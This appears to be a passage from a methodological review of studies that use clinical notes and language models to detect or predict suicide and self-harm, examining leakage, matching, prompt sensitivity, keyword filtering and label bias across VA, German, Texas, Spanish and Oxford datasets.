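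Still, matching helps show whether subtler predictors can distinguish patients of similar risk, which an ordinary comparison can hide. Pigoni, Delvecchio and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning and the prediction of suicide in psychiatric populations*, point out that in studies mixing psychiatric patients with others, a psychiatric diagnosis is such a strong predictor that it overshadows subtler ones. Matching on REACH-VET removes most of the diagnosis's advantage as a predictor.

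Matching patients on risk doesn't remove every difference in the structured data, though. Women made up 3.6% of the veterans who died and 6.9% of the controls, while Black veterans made up 5.2% and 10.6%, respectively. A text model can detect a patient's sex from words like "his", so a little of the apparent gain from text may come from information already in the demographic fields.

### Notes from the last days before a death

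Levis and colleagues removed all notes from the five days before each death, and Levy and colleagues removed those from the six days before. VA staff often document calls with the family after a suicide, and the recorded date of death can be wrong by several days, so a note dated before the recorded death may mention the suicide. Removing these notes helps prevent leakage, in which information about the outcome gets into the data used to predict it.

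Even a few such notes can raise the AUC noticeably. Suppose a share *q* of the cases have a note so revealing that the model ranks them above every control:

AUC with leakage = q + (1 − q) × AUC without leakage

Starting from 0.62, leaked notes for 10% of the cases would raise the AUC to 0.66, and for 20% to about 0.70.

The cutoff also removes legitimate notes. If a veteran saw a doctor three days before dying, a system in daily use would have the note from that visit, and it might be the most informative one.

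The cutoff may also leave some leakage, because the researchers counted back from the death rather than from the injury that caused it. Some people die from a suicide attempt a week or more later, and their hospital notes describe the fatal act. Among the most influential terms in Levis and colleagues' 30-day models were "self-inflicted", "intensive care unit" and "trach", the usual abbreviation for a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck for breathing. These terms have other possible explanations. "Hospice" was also on the list, and serious physical illness is a risk factor for suicide. Excluding every note written after the final injury would show how much any leakage affects the results.

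### Nine combinations of risk tier and time window

Levy and colleagues divided the patients into three tiers by REACH-VET percentile: high (the top 1%), moderate (2 to 24) and low (25 to 100). In each tier, they trained separate models on notes from the last 30, 90 and 270 days. They compared three language-model encoders, which turn text into numbers, with counts of words and word pairs. The table gives the AUCs:

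| Risk tier | Days of notes | Best encoder, text only | Word counts, text only | Best model with text and patient characteristics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 30 | 0.644 | 0.629 | 0.687 |
| Low | 90 | 0.641 | 0.611 | 0.690 |
| Low | 270 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.714 |
| Moderate | 30 | 0.593 | 0.546 | 0.698 |
| Moderate | 90 | 0.621 | 0.616 | 0.689 |
| Moderate | 270 | 0.624 | 0.596 | 0.683 |
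| High | 30 | 0.611 | 0.604 | 0.751 |
| High | 90 | 0.548 | 0.561 | 0.691 |
| High | 270 | 0.523 | 0.519 | 0.678 |

The lowest figure for any encoder was 0.511, in the high-risk tier with 270 days of notes. That tier is small, and the published standard errors are consistent with a test set containing only about 90 suicides. The confidence interval of every text-only model in the tier includes 0.5 with either 90 or 270 days of notes, so the text may have added nothing there.

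One likely reason is that high-risk patients had much more text, about 214 notes each compared with 33 in the low-risk tier. Because scores were averaged by patient, one alarming note among 200 hardly changes the patient's score. The VA's prevention work may also contribute. REACH-VET prompts staff to contact the patients at the very top of this tier, and if that keeps some of them alive, they count as controls even though their notes look like those of the cases.

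Levy and colleagues conclude that longer documentation helps with low-risk patients, because the AUC for that group rose with the length of the window. But it rose only for the models that included patient characteristics. From text alone, the best AUC fell slightly, from 0.644 to 0.630. The windows also cover somewhat different patients, since a patient needs at least one note in a window to be included. In Dimambro and colleagues' version of the data, only 2,842 of the 4,584 veterans who died (62%) had a note in the 30-day window, so a system that relies on recent notes can't rank the other 38%.

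Adding patient characteristics raised the AUC in every row, most of all in the high-risk tier. The matching neutralised only one summary of the structured data. The top percentile includes both the 0.1% whom the VA contacts and patients at much lower risk, and the individual variables can still help distinguish some of them. The researchers did not test the characteristics without the text, so the AUC of 0.751 could come almost entirely from structured data.

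### Encoders and word counts

In seven of the nine text-only comparisons, the best of the three encoders beat word counts, and its average lead across all nine was 0.014. This overstates the encoders' advantage, because the best one was chosen for each comparison after the test results were known. Individually, Clinical BigBird was on average 0.009 better than word counts, Clinical Longformer was equal, and BioClinicalBERT was 0.002 worse.

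These encoders are older and much smaller than the language models now in general use, and Levy and colleagues did not fine-tune them because the secure computing environment had too little capacity. They also removed punctuation and common words such as "was" from the notes. That does little harm to word counts, but the encoders were trained on ordinary sentences and probably lost some of the context they depend on. The small lead is therefore weak evidence about what a newer or fine-tuned model could do.

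The word counts may have been at a disadvantage too. Dimambro and colleagues also used word counts from the last 30 days and the same type of classifier, but their AUCs were higher than those of Levy and colleagues' best encoder in all three tiers:

| Risk tier | Levy and colleagues, word counts | Levy and colleagues, best encoder | Dimambro and colleagues, word counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
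| Low | 0.629 | 0.644 | 0.67 |
| Moderate | 0.546 | 0.593 | 0.65 |
| High | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.62 |

In the moderate tier, the two sets of word counts differ by about 0.10, far more than the encoders gained over word counts anywhere. Dimambro and colleagues kept one more day of notes before each death, but leakage on that day can't plausibly explain the gap, because by the formula above 23% of the cases would need a giveaway note that day.

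The vocabulary is a more plausible explanation. Levy and colleagues discarded every term that appeared in fewer than 1% of notes, while Dimambro and colleagues kept terms found in at least 100 notes, or about 0.1% of the notes in the moderate tier. Rare words such as "gun", an influential term in the 2023 study, may carry much of the useful information. The two teams also tested on different random samples of patients, so I would not rely on the smaller differences in the table.

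Dimambro and colleagues also tried 516 measures based on dictionaries of emotional and social words. These measures gave AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.60 on their own. When combined with word counts, they gave AUCs of 0.69 in the low tier, 0.66 in the moderate tier and 0.61 in the high tier, close to the results from word counts alone.

A model with an AUC in this range has little practical use. At the default threshold, Dimambro and colleagues' word-count model for the high-risk tier flagged no patients, and its accuracy was 81% only because 81% of the test set were controls.

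### Studies with other controls or outcomes

The VA's work on notes began with a much smaller study, *Predicting the Risk of Suicide by Analyzing the Text of Clinical Notes* (Poulin, Shiner and colleagues, 2014). The researchers randomly sampled 100 veterans who died by suicide in 2009 and excluded 30 who had not used VA care in the year before. They compared the other 70 with 70 veterans who had used no mental health services and 70 who had been psychiatric inpatients. The groups were matched on sex, age, hospital and disability status, but not on estimated risk.

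Models based on single words were right about 59% of the time on average, and models based on word pairs 64%. These figures apparently come from separating the veterans who died by suicide from the psychiatric inpatients, where guessing would give 50%. With 140 patients, the 95% confidence interval for 64% runs from about 56% to 72%. Models that sorted patients into all three groups were right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, but this task is easier because one group had no mental health care for the notes to describe. The researchers used notes up to the day before each death, which could have included the kind of misdated notes that Levis and colleagues later guarded against.

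McCoy, Castro and colleagues looked beyond veterans in *Improving prediction of suicide and accidental death after discharge from general hospitals* (2016), which tested whether discharge notes improve the prediction of suicide after a medical or surgical stay. They used about 845,000 discharges (Healio, 2016) from two academic medical centres between 2005 and 2013, and took the deaths from Massachusetts records. People who leave a general hospital differ widely in their risk of suicide, so structured data can account for much of the difference between them, which matching rules out in the VA studies.

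Mitra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-discharge suicide prediction among US veterans*, show how much the choice of controls matters even within the VA. They compared 7,778 hospital discharges followed by suicide within 180 days with 38,890 other discharges, matched only on type and date. Even before they added information about patients' social circumstances, their random forest had an AUC of 0.836, well above the 0.751 that Levy and colleagues reached with notes and structured data together.

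Mitra and colleagues then used a transformer model to find 12 kinds of social and behavioural information in the notes, including social isolation, money problems, unstable housing, legal trouble and violence. Adding these and an index of neighbourhood deprivation raised the AUC from 0.836 to 0.843 and the AUPRC from 0.574 to 0.599. Part of the gain may come from the neighbourhood index, which doesn't depend on notes. But the 12 yes-or-no factors capture only a fraction of what the notes contain, so text might add more than this result shows.

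The gain looks larger among the patients at highest risk. In the top 5% of the test set, the estimated precision for the general population of discharges rose by about a sixth, from 0.91% to 1.07%. However, some veterans had discharges in both the training and test years, and for long prediction periods the AUC was slightly lower among patients who were not in the training data.

Previous suicide attempts and suicidal ideation were among the most influential inputs in Mitra and colleagues' models. Tsui and colleagues (2021, cited by Levis and colleagues) combined notes with structured data to predict first-time suicide attempts, so no case had an earlier recorded attempt that could inform the prediction.

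Studying a narrow group of patients can lower the AUC even when cases and controls aren't matched. Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *NLP-enriched social determinants of health improve prediction of suicide death*, studied 197,581 veterans discharged from psychiatric hospitals. Their best model, which used structured data and social factors from the notes, had an AUC of only 0.64. The networks that predicted self-harm in South Carolina and Florida had AUCs of 0.882 and 0.817, but their controls came from the general patient population, as Bunnell and colleagues describe for Florida.

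In Yang and colleagues' study, social factors recorded as diagnostic codes improved the AUC by about 3%, and social factors from the notes improved it by a further 1.7% to 1.8%. In the published version, *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, adding psychiatric symptoms and pain from the notes raised the AUC by another 0.1% to 0.4%, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

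## Language models on clinical notes: small and pre-filtered tests

Newer language models might do better than the small encoders that Levy and colleagues used to predict veterans' deaths. But most tests of newer models on real clinical notes measure how well they detect suicidality, which is easier than predicting death. Many of these tests are small, and several used notes that a keyword search or another model had already selected.

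### Llama 2 on 100 German admission notes

Wiest, Verhees and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models*, prompted versions of Llama 2 to decide whether psychiatric patients were suicidal. They ran the models on a local hospital computer, which kept patient data inside the hospital. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, so the results come from a model several generations old.

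The test used 100 admission notes drawn at random from the 2023 records of an acute psychiatric ward in Dresden. A resident and a consultant psychiatrist agreed on the correct answer for each note, counting suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts as positive. The notes were not filtered by keyword, but staff must assess suicidality at every admission, so nearly every note probably contained a relevant statement.

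The best result came from Emgerman, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for German, with three worked examples in the prompt:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Suicidal** | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| **Not suicidal** | 4 | 45 | 49 |

The paper reports a sensitivity of 83.0%, a specificity of 91.8% and an accuracy of 87.5%. Accuracy here is the share of all notes that the model classified correctly (85 of 97, or 87.6%; the reported figure differs slightly because the paper averages over random resamples). Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, is 87.4%. The two are almost equal because about half of the patients were suicidal. If only 5% had been, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given an accuracy of 91%, while balanced accuracy would still have been 87.4%.

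The table covers only 97 of the 100 notes. Some of the models' answers were wordy, and the program that extracted a yes or no from them may have failed on a few. In *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, Saha and Edgcomb (2026) recommend either always excluding unreadable answers or always counting them as errors. Counting the three missing notes as errors would lower accuracy to 85% and, if all three patients were suicidal, sensitivity to 78% (40 of 51).

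Even without this problem, 48 positive notes are too few for a precise estimate. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion p observed in n cases, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The model detected 40 of the 48 positive notes, a sensitivity of 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 91%. It might therefore miss as few as one suicidal patient in eleven or as many as three in ten. The interval for specificity is 81% to 97%. Estimating a sensitivity of 83% to within five percentage points would take about 217 positive notes, or about 440 notes in total from this ward.

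Wiest and colleagues write that sensitivity should approach 100% in clinical use, even if that means more false alarms. A test with 48 suicidal patients is too small to confirm that a model meets this standard. If the model had found all 48, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval would still have been 93%.

### Changing the prompt

The researchers tried five prompts with three versions of the model. Each cell gives sensitivity and specificity in per cent, on what were meant to be the same 100 notes:

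| Prompt | Emgerman | Sauerkraut (also German) | Standard Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 43 / 90 | 88 / 61 | 85 / 63 |
| One example | 75 / 84 | 54 / 94 | 79 / 67 |
| Two examples | 87 / 75 | 75 / 88 | 88 / 70 |
| Three examples | 83 / 92 | 56 / 98 | 73 / 88 |
| Explanation first, then answer | 17 / 76 | 81 / 78 | 64 / 63 |

Emgerman's sensitivity ranged from 17% to 87% depending on the prompt, and its balanced accuracy from 46% to 87%. (The paper's text gives its specificity with the question alone as 98.8%, but the results table has 89.8%, which matches 44 of 49 notes.)

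The examples may have changed how readily the models answered "yes" as much as how well they recognised suicidality. Given one example, Sauerkraut lost 33 points of sensitivity and gained 33 points of specificity, so its balanced accuracy stayed at 74%. The answers in the three examples were "no", "yes" and "no". If the researchers added them in that order, sensitivity fell after a "no" or rose after a "yes" in eight of the nine steps.

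The last prompt used a form of chain-of-thought prompting. The model first explained whether the patient had suicidal thoughts and then, given a second prompt, answered true or false based on its explanation. With this method, Emgerman flagged a smaller share of the suicidal patients than of the others, which is worse than guessing. The failure may be limited to these older models. Kormilitzin and colleagues also drew on chain-of-thought techniques in their prompt for Gemma 3, a Google model from 2025, and it performed well on the Oxford notes. They found that the best prompt varied substantially from model to model.

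The 87.5% is also the best of 15 results on one set of notes, so it is somewhat too high an estimate for new notes. The standard deviation of balanced accuracy was about four points for most combinations. If ten of them had a true balanced accuracy of 80%, the highest score among them would be expected to be about 86% by chance. The actual effect would be smaller because all the combinations were tested on the same notes and their errors overlap. Saha and Edgcomb advise developers to refine prompts on separate notes and exclude those notes from the final results. The Oxford team did this, refining its prompt on 542 notes and checking it on another 542 before testing it on 268.

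### Sentences from patients with depression

*Natural language processing to identify suicidal ideation and anhedonia* (2025) describes a transformer trained specifically for psychiatric notes, not a general chat model with a prompt. Its developers first trained it on about 190,000 mental health notes, then fine-tuned it on notes about patients with major depression from a network of more than 70 mental health sites in Texas.

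Clinicians labelled single sentences as describing suicidal ideation with intent or a plan, ideation without either (or with intent unknown), anhedonia (the inability to feel pleasure), or none of these. Eight of them first labelled the same 94 sentences and reached an agreement of only 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two annotators. After they discussed their differences and revised the training materials, agreement rose to 0.80 on 78 new sentences. This suggests that clinicians can apply the definitions consistently after training, but 0.47 is probably closer to how well they would agree without it. Two of the eight left before the main round of labelling.

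The main results in *Natural language processing to identify suicidal ideation and anhedonia* come from 1,016 notes that the developers had set aside for validation. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged items that are truly negative:

| | Ideation with intent or plan | Ideation without intent or plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.77 | 0.83 |
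| Negative predictive value | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The first four numbers in each column can't all come from the same set of decisions. In the first column, a precision of 0.95 with that sensitivity and specificity requires about 82% of the items to be positive, but the negative predictive value would then be about 0.73, far below the published 0.98. If the specificity is the wrong figure, the other three imply that it was about 0.98 and that a quarter of the items were positive.

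The difference matters to anyone using the model elsewhere. If 5% of items were positive, precision would be about 74% at a specificity of 0.98, but only 18% at 0.77. It is also unclear what the researchers counted as one item, because they labelled sentences but reported the test size in notes.

The validation notes came from the same Texas network as the training notes, so this was not external validation. The researchers apparently split the data by note rather than by patient. The 4,461 notes came from 3,305 patients, so some patients probably had notes in both sets, perhaps with text copied from one note to another. This overlap could raise the scores slightly.

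After the researchers applied the model, 81.9% of patients had information about suicidality in the database, up from 71.4%. This includes patients for whom suicidality was recorded as absent. In the discussion section, however, the researchers compare the 81.9% with the 37.7% of depressed patients who have had suicidal ideation according to earlier research, as though both figures were shares of patients who had been suicidal.

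### What a filter does to the score

The Texas researchers used a keyword search to find text with many positive examples, then dropped notes shorter than 100 words. Such a filter saves annotators a lot of reading but, as in the South London tests, it leaves out suicidality described in unexpected wording, so the test doesn't count those cases as missed. But the filter also makes the test harder by removing most of the easy negatives, such as notes about a repeat prescription.

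Searches for the same keywords can produce samples with very different proportions of positive cases. *Leveraging Contextual Relatedness to Identify Suicide Documentation in Clinical Notes* (Workman, Goulet and colleagues, 2023) reports on 1,000 notes containing "suicide" or "suicidal" from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, one per patient. Only 1.57% documented actual suicidality, because many notes include standard questionnaires that contain these words. In the South London psychiatric records, nearly half of the sentences with such a word were positive. If the Llama 2 model had the same sensitivity and specificity on the veterans' notes as it had in Dresden, its precision would fall from 91% to about 14%.

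The preprint describes the network that learned from diagnostic codes and then found suicidality in uncoded notes. Its title calls the method zero-shot learning, a term that now usually means prompting a language model without examples. Here it means that the network never saw a human label for suicidality during training. The method is older technology:

1. Take 20,000 notes that have a code for self-harm and contain the string "suicid", and 20,000 notes without such a code.
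2. Find words that are prominent only in the first group.
3. For each of these words, use word2vec to list the 50 words with the most similar vectors.
4. Give each prominent word a weight in each note, which is higher if words from its list occur close by.
5. Train a small neural network on these weights.

The 94% accuracy for uncoded notes is a precision, because clinicians reviewed only uncoded notes that contained "suicid" and that the network scored at 0.90 or higher. They looked for risk factors as well as suicidality, so some of the notes counted as correct may not document suicidal thoughts or acts.

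The AUC of 0.946 that Bunnell and colleagues cite for this network is doubtful too. The preprint gives that figure for a different network, built by Cusick and colleagues. The figure may have been attributed to the wrong network, or the two networks may have had the same AUC by coincidence. Workman and colleagues tested their own network against two psychologists' labels for 200 notes, half of which had a self-harm code. An AUC from that sample would describe performance on a mix of notes that the researchers had chosen.

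Filtering matters most when the collection is enormous. Martínez-Alcalá, Peñaranda-Navazo and colleagues, in *Validating LLM-Based extraction of clinical events* (2026), present a system for BIFAP, a Spanish database with more than 2 billion free-text records on 30 million patients. It works in stages:

1. More than 70 text patterns select records that may concern suicide.
2. Qwen 2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives a sample of them provisional labels. This version has 14 billion parameters and dates from 2024.
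3. Experts review 5,040 texts and sort them into completed suicide, suicide attempt, suicidal ideation and unrelated text.
4. The researchers fine-tune smaller models on the reviewed labels.
5. A fast encoder classifies each record, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model or a person takes over when the encoder is uncertain.

The preliminary F1 scores are 0.968 for completed suicide and 0.931 for suicidal ideation. The first score is for detecting deaths already recorded, not predicting them.

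Both scores apply only to texts that passed the filter, so relevant records that the filter missed don't count against them. Suppose the classifier's precision and sensitivity for ideation are both 0.931, and the patterns find 88% of the relevant records, as the extended search did in the South London autism study. Overall sensitivity would be 0.82 (0.88 × 0.931) and F1 would fall to 0.87. If the patterns found only 60%, F1 would be 0.70. Nobody has published the share of relevant records that the patterns find in BIFAP, and estimating it would require a sample of records that matched no pattern.

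The system flagged 9% of cases as too uncertain to classify, most often because it could not tell whether a text was related to suicide. Martínez-Alcalá and colleagues acknowledge that 9% of a database this size is too many records for people to review. If the published scores rely on human answers for any of these cases, a fully automatic version would do worse.

Kormilitzin and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, rather than keywords, to find notes with possible self-harm. It flagged 11,655 notes from 1,000 patients, and the researchers randomly selected 1,352 for annotation. Judging by the number of timing labels, only about 31% of those contained self-harm. Because the filter let through so many notes without self-harm, it may have missed little, but the annotators did not check the notes it rejected. Removing easy negatives made the test harder, while leaving out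 any self-harm that the filter missed made it easier, so the published F1 score of 0.92 could be too high or too low for ordinary notes.

### When a model suggests the labels

In the Spanish project, a language model suggested initial labels and experts then reviewed them. This is faster than labeling from scratch, but a reviewer may accept a plausible label even if it is wrong. The errors that remain in the reference labels then match the model's own errors.

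Take 1,000 texts with yes-or-no labels, of which the suggesting model gets 900 right. The reviewers correct 70 of its 100 errors and overlook 30. Scored against the reviewed labels, the model appears to be right on 930 texts. Now test an unrelated model that is also right 90% of the time, with independent errors. It agrees with the reference on 873 of the 970 correctly labelled texts and on 3 of the 30 wrongly labelled ones:

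| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model that suggested the labels | 90% | 93.0% |
| Unrelated model | 90% | 87.6% |

Two equally good models are now more than five points apart. A model from the same family as the one that suggested the labels could also benefit, to the extent that it makes the same errors. So could any model trained on the reviewed labels, since they contain the same kind of mistakes. Both may be true of the Qwen models that the Spanish researchers fine-tuned.

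The poster reports more than 90% agreement between annotators, but annotators who accept the same wrong suggestion also agree. How much the suggestions influenced the labels is unknown, and the effect could be small if the reviewers were careful. The researchers could measure it by having experts label a few hundred of the texts without seeing any suggestions. The Oxford annotators were not exposed to this influence because the small Gemma model only selected notes and did not suggest labels.

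### Newer and older models on the same notes

Comparing models across these studies reveals little about the models, because the notes, definitions and filters all differ. Testing models on the same notes is much more informative. However, *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* found that the studies it reviewed drew on 42 medical institutions but only one public dataset, so most groups test their systems on records that nobody else can use.

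Kormilitzin and colleagues made one. They compared the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which they prompted but did not retrain, with RoBERTa, a much smaller transformer from 2019 that they fine-tuned on labelled notes. The table gives F1 scores on the same test set:

| | RoBERTa, 542 training notes | RoBERTa, 1,084 training notes | Gemma 3, prompted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm present | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
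| Within 90 days | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Longer ago | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Timing unknown | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

With 542 training notes, RoBERTa scored 0.16 lower than Gemma, a newer model, at detecting self-harm. With twice as many, the gap shrank to 0.05 and the confidence intervals overlapped (0.80 to 0.92 for RoBERTa and 0.88 to 0.96 for Gemma). Much of Gemma's advantage is therefore that it needs fewer labelled notes, though it still needs some because the researchers used them to write and check the prompt.

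Gemma had its largest lead in the two rare timing categories, where RoBERTa had few examples to learn from. Each category made up 6% to 7% of the annotated notes, or fewer than 20 notes in a test set of this size, so the scores are very uncertain. The human annotators also found timing harder, with a kappa of 0.71 for when self-harm happened, compared with 0.86 for whether a note described it.

The researchers then simplified the task to distinguishing recent self-harm from everything else and retrained RoBERTa for it. RoBERTa now had the higher F1 score, 0.81 to Gemma's 0.74. It found about 42 of the 51 notes with recent self-harm, and Gemma found about 37.

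That lead may be exaggerated. The researchers used the same Gemma prompt in both comparisons, but in the second they counted a note as recent only if the model had also marked self-harm as present. This extra condition can only remove flags, yet the published figures imply about 45 flags for recent self-harm in the first comparison and 48 in the second, so the two sets of results are slightly inconsistent. With Gemma's earlier score of 0.79, RoBERTa would be ahead by only 0.02.

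Other comparisons on the same notes found small differences between newer models and good older ones. In the Melbourne triage notes, logistic regression using evidence from a language model had an AUPRC 0.01 higher than that of a fine-tuned ClinicalBERT. For the children's visits in Los Angeles, Llama 3.3 did slightly worse than medical sentence vectors when each used only text.

Gemma also made the same kinds of errors as older systems. It sometimes mistook template wording in a risk assessment for actual self-harm, and it overlooked brief mentions in long accounts of a patient's life. It treated "a few weeks ago" as outside the 90-day window, and sometimes labelled an event recent even though the note gave an explicit date before the window. Kormilitzin and colleagues attribute many of the errors to notes that even the expert annotators found ambiguous.

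A stronger model might avoid the errors that don't come from ambiguity. The Oxford team compressed Gemma 3 to run on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, and larger models generally did better in their tests. Gemma 3 was more than a year old when they published in June 2026, and these comparisons include none of the leading models of late 2026. Privacy rules are one reason, because the strongest commercial models usually run on their developers' servers, where hospitals often can't send identifiable notes.

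## How much each cause contributes to the spread

The language model studies used different notes, definitions and filters as well as different models, and the other studies vary at least as much. The table below compares the main results. It includes the positive likelihood ratio (LR+), which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). An LR+ of 10 means that the system flags true cases at ten times the rate it flags non-cases.

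An asterisk marks a figure calculated from other published numbers. NR means the researchers did not report the figure. A dash means the study's main result was an AUC with no single threshold.

| Study and target | Notes and patients | Unit; reference label | Positives | Sens. | Spec. | Prec. | LR+ | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Detection** | | | | | | | | |
| Fernandes and colleagues, ideation | Psychiatric notes and letters | Mention; annotators | 60%* | 0.88 | 0.88* | 0.92 | 7* | NR |
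| The same, attempts | Psychiatric notes and letters | Mention; annotators | 78%* | 0.98 | 0.30* | 0.83 | 1.4* | NR |
| Obeid and colleagues, self-harm | Hospital notes from within a day | Patient; codes | 50% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 50* | 0.999 |
| The same | Hospital notes from within a day | Patient; chart review | 42% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 7* | 0.981 |
| Bunnell and colleagues, self-harm | Hospital notes from within a day | Patient; codes | 35% | 0.95 | 0.96* | 0.93 | 24* | 0.987 |
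| Bejan and colleagues, ideation ever | All notes, top 200 patients | Patient; chart review | 98.5% | NR | NR | 0.985 | NR | NR (AUPRC 0.986) |
| Rozova and colleagues, self-harm | Triage notes, Melbourne | Visit; annotators | 1.4% | 0.79 | 0.997* | 0.79 | 270* | 0.99 |
| The same | Triage notes, regional hospital | Visit; annotators | 1.7% | 0.73 | 0.995* | 0.71 | 140* | 0.99 |
| Zhong and colleagues, suicidal behaviour | Notes on pregnant women without a code | Patient; chart review | 2.9%* | 0.96* | 0.93* | 0.30 | 14* | NR |
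| Edgcomb and colleagues (2026), suicidality or self-injury | Children's emergency notes plus structured data | Visit; annotators | 46% | – | – | – | – | 0.977 |
| Wiest and colleagues, suicidality | Psychiatric admission notes | Note; two psychiatrists | 49%* | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.91* | 10* | NR |
| Kormilitzin and colleagues, self-harm | Mental health notes chosen by a model | Note; annotators | 31%* | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 30* | NR |
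| Carson and colleagues (2019), attempt in past year | Earlier notes on adolescent inpatients | Patient; survey | 40% | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 1.1* | 0.68 |
| **Prediction** | | | | | | | | |
| Obeid and colleagues, self-harm | Notes from 1 to 6 months before | Patient; codes | 50% | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 6* | 0.882 |
| Bunnell and colleagues, self-harm | Notes from 1 to 6 months before | Patient; codes | 33% | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 6* | 0.817 |
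| Levy and colleagues, death by suicide | Veterans' earlier notes, controls of equal risk | Patient; death records | about 17% | – | – | – | – | 0.511–0.644 |

Results on ScAN don't fit these columns, because they are averages over several labels.

Ranking the systems by precision would be a mistake because precision depends on the share of positives in the test. The South London attempt tool and the Melbourne system have similar precision, 0.83 and 0.79, but their positive likelihood ratios (LR+) are 1.4 and about 270. Positives made up 78% of the South London test and 1.4% of the Melbourne test. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, calculated that a system with an LR+ of 10 would have a precision of 0.1% if one person in 10,000 were a case, 17% if 2% were and 66% if 16% were. Prevalence is the only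 cause on the list whose effect on precision follows from arithmetic alone, and it has no direct effect on AUC.

The likelihood ratio doesn't rank the systems fairly either. Most of the negatives in Melbourne were people who had come to hospital with something like chest pain, who are easy to exclude. The South London tool's negatives were harder to exclude because every passage it classified already contained a term for a suicide attempt.

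### Comparisons within one study

A comparison is most informative when the same researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same. The table below lists the closest cases. The same improvement in separating positives from negatives raises AUC less when AUC is already near its maximum, so the last column gives the change in d, the difference between the average scores of positives and negatives in standard deviations. d is calculated from AUC = Φ(d/√2), which assumes normally distributed scores.

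| What changed | Where | AUC | Change in d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection to prediction | South Carolina | 0.999 to 0.882 | −2.7 |
| Detection to prediction | Florida | 0.987 to 0.817 | −1.9 |
| Any suicidality or self-injury to self-injury without suicidal intent | Los Angeles, 2024 | 0.975 to 0.801 | −1.6 |
| Codes to chart review as the label | South Carolina | 0.999 to 0.981 | −1.4 |
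| All children to those with disruptive disorders | Los Angeles, 2026 | 0.977 to 0.858 | −1.3 |
| Naïve Bayes to the best network, detection | South Carolina, 2012–2017 | 0.908 to 0.988 | +1.3 |
| Naïve Bayes to the network, detection | Florida | 0.947 to 0.987 | +0.9 |
| Naïve Bayes to the network, prediction | Florida | 0.757 to 0.817 | +0.3 |
| Text to text plus patient characteristics | High-risk veterans, 30 days | 0.611 to 0.751 | +0.6 |
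| All structured data to the same plus text | Los Angeles, 2026 | 0.965 to 0.977 | +0.3 |
| Original hospital to another hospital | Melbourne | 0.99 to 0.99 | about 0 |

Changing the task from detection to prediction has the largest effect when measured in d. In AUC, the fall of 0.170 in Florida is slightly smaller than the fall of 0.174 from narrowing the target in Los Angeles. The Florida fall is 35% of the whole range from 0.511 to 0.999, or 43% if measured in d. The size of the South Carolina fall in d is less certain, because small changes in an AUC near 1, such as 0.999, produce large changes in d. Using the 0.984 that the same network reached on the 2012–2017 records, the drop in d would be 1.4 instead of 2.7. In both studies, the prediction tests also left out everyone without earlier notes, so the task was not the only thing that changed.

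**Labels.** The South Carolina comparison of codes with chart review isolates the effect of labels unusually well, because the researchers scored the same output against both. The effect could be much larger at hospitals with worse coding. Rozova and colleagues cite a systematic review in which codes for intentional self-injury had an average precision of 63.8% and an average sensitivity of 35.5%. At that precision, 36.2% of coded patients are wrongly coded. If those patients resembled any other non-cases, even a perfect detector would rank them no higher than the controls, and its AUC measured against the codes would be 1 − 0.362/2, or about 0.82. In South Carolina, the network gave wrongly coded patients scores like those of true cases, so its measured accuracy was higher against the codes than against chart review.

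**Algorithm.** The algorithm's share of the spread depends on the scale used to measure it. In Florida, replacing naïve Bayes with a network accounts for 8% of the full AUC range but 20% of the range in d. Naïve Bayes is also a weak baseline, since the random forest reached an AUC of 0.981 in the same study. Among the veterans, the best language-model encoders beat word counts by only 0.014 on average. Pigoni and colleagues list a study by Wang and colleagues that combined text mining with sociodemographic data in patients with mood disorders. Logistic regression and a support vector machine both reached an AUC of 0.94, and a convolutional network reached 0.97. The network's advantage was clearer in sensitivity, at 0.89 against 0.74 for logistic regression.

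Preparing the text can matter as much as choosing a model. When Rozova and colleagues trained their system on raw triage notes, without correcting spelling or expanding abbreviations, its AUPRC was 0.81 instead of 0.85. Letting it use 10,706 words and phrases instead of about 1,900 raised the AUPRC only to 0.86.

**Structured data.** The benefit of adding text depends on what other data the system has. In Los Angeles, text alone did much better than codes and the chief concern, but it added little to the full structured data, which included the nurses' suicide screening answers. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* (Arowosegbe and Oyelade, 2023) concludes from 20 studies that combining text with structured data gives much more accurate results than either alone, but does not estimate the gain. The Los Angeles results suggest that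 the gain varies.

**Patients.** The drop of 0.12 for children with disruptive disorders occurred with the same system, label and hospitals. But it doesn't reflect only how hard these children's notes are to classify, because the diagnosis comes from the same visit.

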